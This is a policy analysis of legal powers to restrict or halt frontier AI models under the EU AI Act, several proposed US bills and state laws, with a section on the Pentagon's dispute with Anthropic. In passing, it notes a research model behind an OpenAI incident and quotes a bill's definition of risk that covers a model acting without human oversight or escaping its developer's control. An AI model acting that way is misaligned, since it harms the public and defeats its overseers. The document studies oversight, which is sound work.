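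The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by sending the Office a formal alert.

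Article 93 contains the strongest powers. It lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is also meant to disable copies that customers already have. A recall would achieve little once a developer had published the model's weights.

Oddly, the article requires less evidence for withdrawing a model than for a milder measure. The Commission can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can take the model off the market if it simply finds this "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would be unwise to rely on this difference, because EU law also requires its measures to be proportionate, and a judge would ask why a milder one was not enough.

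The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The two sides may also negotiate, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

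A provider that disobeys an order, or refuses to provide information or access, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The provider can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court within two months. The order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

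The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market since then, and four months is too short for these powers to have built up a record like that of the FDA's clinical holds. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

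The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not have acted against the research model chiefly responsible for OpenAI's July incident. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal independence. If its staff find that an American model is dangerous, the commissioners, who are politicians, may worry that acting against it would cause a trade dispute with the United States.

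### Three proposals in Congress

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to certain frontier (most advanced) models. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that the order cut the access period to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts. The order also expressly rejected mandatory licensing.

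On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its July incident, two representatives planned to introduce an "AI Kill Switch Act". It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to build the technical means to do so, so that they could carry out such an order quickly. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, reached the House the same day, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

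Two more proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November and then released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

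| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for a new model | The developer may release it unless the government objects | The developer needs approval first | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Who tests it | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
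| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval works as the control | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The draft SAFE AI Act would give government the most control over AI development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

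The proposed legislation's emergency power is narrower than its ordinary one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would receive that power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would probably lack most of the testing needed to know which one to halt.

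Developers are also trying to shape these laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

### How an emergency order would work

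The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is unusually detailed about orders to stop a model. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would therefore cover research models, which the EU's powers can miss.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would amount to a serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but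 the disaster can be years away. A company's lawyers would certainly argue for a narrower reading, and a judge might well accept it.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

Suppose that happens on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. He must show the developer the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If he issues a final order with a written finding on 10 April, it lasts until 9 July. He can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new finding on the current facts. If he issues no final order, the provisional one lapses on 15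 April at the latest.

The developer generally cannot go to court until there is a final order, so in this example the model stays stopped for 40 days without a judge's involvement. A developer that applied on the first day could reduce this to about 30. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. He cannot simply issue another one on the same facts, which limits the damage, but 45 days is a long delay in this industry.

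A federal court in Washington would hear challenges to a final order. It could cancel the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a test that leaves the Secretary considerable room on technical questions. Filing a challenge would not suspend the order. The earlier hearing would not be very independent, because the Secretary or an officer he chooses would run it. Bank supervisors also decide the cases they bring, but they must hold the hearing before a permanent ban takes effect.

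Other parts of the procedure are better. Each order must state what would end it, as an FDA hold letter does, and the Secretary must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. By default, an order covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer cannot get around it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. Breaking an order can bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. A very rich developer might be willing to pay that, but executives who wilfully break an order also risk ten years in prison.

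### Approval first or an order afterwards

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires the government to show that a model is dangerous. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so uncertainty about the model's safety would count against release, as it does when the FDA reviews a drug trial.

The disadvantage of requiring approval is that every safe model waits too. A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the two costs compare. Let D be the cost of delaying one model for review, H the harm a dangerous model would do before the government could stop it, and s the chance that a review would catch it. Reviewing every model is worthwhile if the chance that a model is dangerous is greater than

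D / (sH).

Suppose a review takes 30 days and each day costs the developer and its customers $20 million, so D is $600 million. If H is $30 billion and reviews catch half of the dangerous models, review pays for itself when more than 4% of models are dangerous. If H is only $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, review is never worthwhile, because more than 120% of models would have to be dangerous. Approval before release is easiest to justify for harms that are very large or that no later order could undo, for example when a developer publishes dangerous weights.

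In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a plan that lets developers release a model if the government's review runs late, because the review requirement would then bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If developers instead had to wait for the review to finish, they would have a reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator, but a slow regulator would also hold up harmless models. The institute also suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

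The July FRONTIER bill is meant to make private assessors useful by giving them a duty to warn. The largest developers would have to hire an assessor, which would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. This incentive is sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the assessor, which may hope to keep the contract.

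American practice already seems closer to approval than the June order suggests. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the Trump administration's current approach, and report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An informal system like this can move fast, but a company that agrees "voluntarily" to delay a model has no formal decision to appeal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticises the government for using legally doubtful existing powers that give the affected company no due process.

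### A regulator the President can dismiss

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the President has always been able to dismiss at will. *Trump v. Slaughter* therefore changes little about the bills. Its main effect is to remove the alternative of an AI commission whose members the President could dismiss only for cause.

The expert official in the July FRONTIER bill, a new Under Secretary for AI Security, would be even less secure. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs Senate confirmation. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before ordering a halt, but could ignore the advice.

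If an agency has to issue an order to stop a model, a President who controls the agency can protect a friendly developer by preventing the order. If developers need the agency's approval, he can punish an unfriendly one by leaving its application unanswered. Congress could limit this kind of punishment with a firm deadline and a right to sue over delay. Protection of a friendly developer is harder to prevent, because courts rarely force an agency to start a case.

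Publicity might help. Section 8 of the July bill requires the Secretary to send each emergency order to Congress within three days, but it has no such rule for warnings he decides not to act on. If he had to send those too, with his reasons for not acting, he would find it more awkward to ignore a warning for political reasons. Congress could still fail to respond, as it did after the inspectors general lost their jobs.

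As an important restraint on misuse, the bill would make Section 8 the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company facing an informal ban on that ground could sue to stop it. This would improve on the present uncertainty, although officials could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason for the ban.

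### What states can and cannot stop

The President cannot dismiss a state's officials, but the main state AI safety laws give those officials no power to halt a model. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

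This was a deliberate choice. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents SB 53 as a way to "trust, but verify", following advice from experts the governor had convened. The law can still act as a weak veto if a developer has promised in its framework not to release a certain kind of model, because the state can then fine the developer for breaking that promise. But the developer writes the promise and can revise it, and a $1 million fine is very little compared with the revenue from a leading model.

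New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and works in much the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, so New York too can punish a developer for hiding a danger but not directly for releasing a dangerous model.

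California may go further. On 7 December state lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a California law could affect how they develop models and who they sell them to. The companies would probably argue in court that one state was regulating the whole country's commerce.

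Congress could also override such a law. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the Act's targets. A Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The December proposals all leave stronger state laws in place, which improves the states' position, but a later compromise in Congress could easily trade those laws away.

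The July bill offered states a smaller role in return. Their attorneys general could choose to receive assessors' reports and could sue the largest developers for up to $1 million a day for breaking the assessment rules, but they could not enforce an emergency order. If the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, a state's lawsuit would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement could probably end it. A state could therefore act if the federal government did nothing, but would have difficulty if federal officials wanted to protect the company.

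### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has used a severe power against an AI developer, though not to stop a dangerous model. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions, The Next Web reported in October.

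The government said Anthropic was a security risk because it could influence its models after supplying them. A military that relies on an AI system has good reason to worry that the supplier might change it or limit its use during an operation. But any company that maintains and updates its own models has a similar ability. Anthropic differed in that it had openly said which uses it objected to, which is why it called the designation retaliation for its speech.

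The Pentagon also had the milder option of buying from another supplier if it disliked the company's terms, and few people would call that illegitimate. A designation goes further by affecting the company's business with other defence contractors, and other AI companies can see from it what may happen if they ask for similar limits. Whether the government needed to do more than switch suppliers is a better test of its motives than whether the risk existed.

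Two courts ruled differently on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

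Anthropic's victory in California against one designation left the other in place, because the two rest on separate laws. An official with two legal routes to the same result can still reach it if a court blocks one. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, where much of the evidence may be secret. Independent review is therefore weakest on a ground that officials can easily invoke against an AI company.

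The FRONTIER Act's rule against informal bans would probably not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon did not claim that Claude posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have to restrict the supply-chain laws to cover such a case, for example by requiring the Pentagon to show that ending the contract would not be enough.
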